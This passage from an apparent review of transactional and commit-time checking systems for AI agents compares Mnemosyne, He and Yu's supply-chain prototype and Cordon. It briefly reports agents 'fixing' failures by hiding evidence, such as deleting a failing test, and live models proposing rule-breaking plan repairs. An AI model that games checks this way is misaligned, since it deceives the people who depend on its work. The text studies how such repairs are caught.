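*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) separates what an agent has observed from what it has proposed. Suppose a family's plan includes an airport pickup, and the flight is delayed. An agent proposes a later pickup as a repair, but a highway closes before the system accepts the change. Mnemosyne discards the proposal and requests a new one that accounts for both the delay and the closure. Each new repair depends only on the last committed state, the declared rules and the list of disruptions that no accepted repair has addressed. In 12 scripted scenarios where another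 failure occurred during a repair, Mnemosyne rejected all 12 outdated proposals and lost no observations.

Haskell similarly handles exceptions by letting information out of the failed attempt while discarding its tentative changes. But observations can go out of date. "The flight is full" stops being true when a passenger cancels, so an agent may need to recheck an old observation before relying on it.

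### Plans that last for minutes

Harris and colleagues thought starvation was unlikely in practice, but the longer a transaction runs, the more likely it is that something it has read will change. Suppose the data changes at random, once a minute on average. A run that lasts $t$ seconds then has a probability of $e^{-t/60}$ of finishing without a conflict. A 20-millisecond memory transaction would have to start over about once in 3,000 runs. An agent's five-minute plan would succeed only 0.7% of the time, so it would need about 148 runs on average. That would take more than 12 hours, with model calls to pay for in each run.

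Letting the model reason before the transaction begins can reduce the problem. In He and Yu's tests, the simulated reasoning took 1.4 seconds on average, while their checks added only 3.22 milliseconds to the commit. The system therefore holds its locks briefly, and other agents don't have to wait for the model. But the information can change while the model is reasoning, and then the plan may fail the check at the end.

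Some of these changes don't matter. If an agent orders 40 pumps after reading that the budget is $10,000, the order may still be fine if the budget has since dropped to $9,000. Haskell would rerun the transaction because the budget changed, and He and Yu's strict mode would also reject the order. Their compatible mode checks whether the order is acceptable under the current values. When information changed for 20% of transactions, the strict mode committed 80.1% and the compatible mode 92.8%. Haskell's rule is reasonable when a rerun takes milliseconds, but wasteful when a model has to reason again each time.

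A system can also repair part of a plan instead of starting over. Chang and Geng tested this on six factory schedules, each with one machine breakdown. Local repair changed 7.2 operations on average, compared with 59.8 when a program recalculated all the remaining work, but the full recalculation found shorter schedules. The test used a scheduling program rather than a language model, so it doesn't show how many model calls an agent would save. But an agent that had already made bookings would have fewer to cancel if it changed less of its plan.

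### Consistent is not the same as right

When a memory transaction passes validation, its reads were consistent and current, but its action may still be a mistake. This is also true of ordinary programs, but a programmer can test a transaction before anyone uses it, while an agent may write a new plan and carry it out immediately. *When AI Agents Commit* and *Mnemosyne* both propose additional checks at the moment of commit. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, also examines the chain of steps behind an effect before releasing it.

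He and Yu's supply-chain agent relies on four kinds of information: stock levels in a database, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The database can commit the order correctly even if the other three have changed. Checking that the certificate file is unchanged isn't enough, because the issuer may have revoked the certificate since the agent read it. He and Yu therefore record both the file's contents and the issuer's confirmation that it is still the current certificate.

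The compatible mode must also check all the current values together. Suppose an agent wants to order 40 units when 20 are already on order and the limit is 100. If the number on order rises to 50, the total would be 90, which is allowed. If instead the limit falls to 80, the total would be 60, which is also allowed. But if both change, the total of 90 would exceed the limit of 80. Checking each change against the old value of the other would miss this.

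He and Yu tested their prototype on 28 scripted cases, 100 times each. PostgreSQL on its own committed the order in every run when the certificate, the policy or the approval had changed, since it has no information about them. He and Yu report that their system handled all 28 cases correctly, but one result contains an error. In that case, the agent orders 60 units when 45 are already on order and the limit is 80. They write that the compatible mode correctly accepted the order because 60 + 45 is no more than 80. The total is 105, and elsewhere in the paper they use the same figures as an example of an order the system must reject. Either they reported the case incorrectly or the prototype accepted an order above the limit. The strict mode rejected it. Even without this error, the scripted cases would only show that the prototype follows its own rules. Many outside services may also be unwilling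 to make the promises the system needs.

Chang and Geng treat everything a model writes as a proposal that an ordinary program must check against declared rules before it takes effect. In their example, an agent reschedules a family's Thanksgiving after the father's flight is delayed. The new plan assumes light afternoon traffic, although the trip now falls in rush hour, and it leaves out the grandmother's pickup. An STM system would have no reason to reject the plan if no other thread had interfered. Their system, Mnemosyne, rejects it because the drive would take too long and because a plan can't silently drop a commitment.

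Mnemosyne also prevents an agent from "fixing" a problem by hiding the evidence, for example by deleting a failing test. Two comparison systems each accepted 20 such repairs. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and still accepted the eight valid repairs.

Chang and Geng ran four cases on Temporal with conventional checks, and Temporal committed all four, including three with harmful changes. With Mnemosyne's checks added, it committed only the valid one. Programmers could write such checks for Temporal themselves, so this small comparison shows what the additional rules contribute rather than a defect in Temporal.

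Chang and Geng also collected 40 proposals from live models, including versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, for repairing plans already in progress. Mnemosyne rejected 16, which suggests that models often propose repairs that break the rules. It committed no invalid repairs, but this is less informative, because a repair counts as invalid only if it breaks the rules Mnemosyne enforces. If nobody had entered the rush-hour driving times, it could have accepted the impossible pickup.

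Both systems can therefore allow a bad decision that breaks no rule. Suppose a shop's agent orders 400 winter coats in May. The stock figures are current, the supplier's certificate is valid, the order is within budget and a manager has approved it. Unless somebody has written a rule about seasonal demand, the order goes through.
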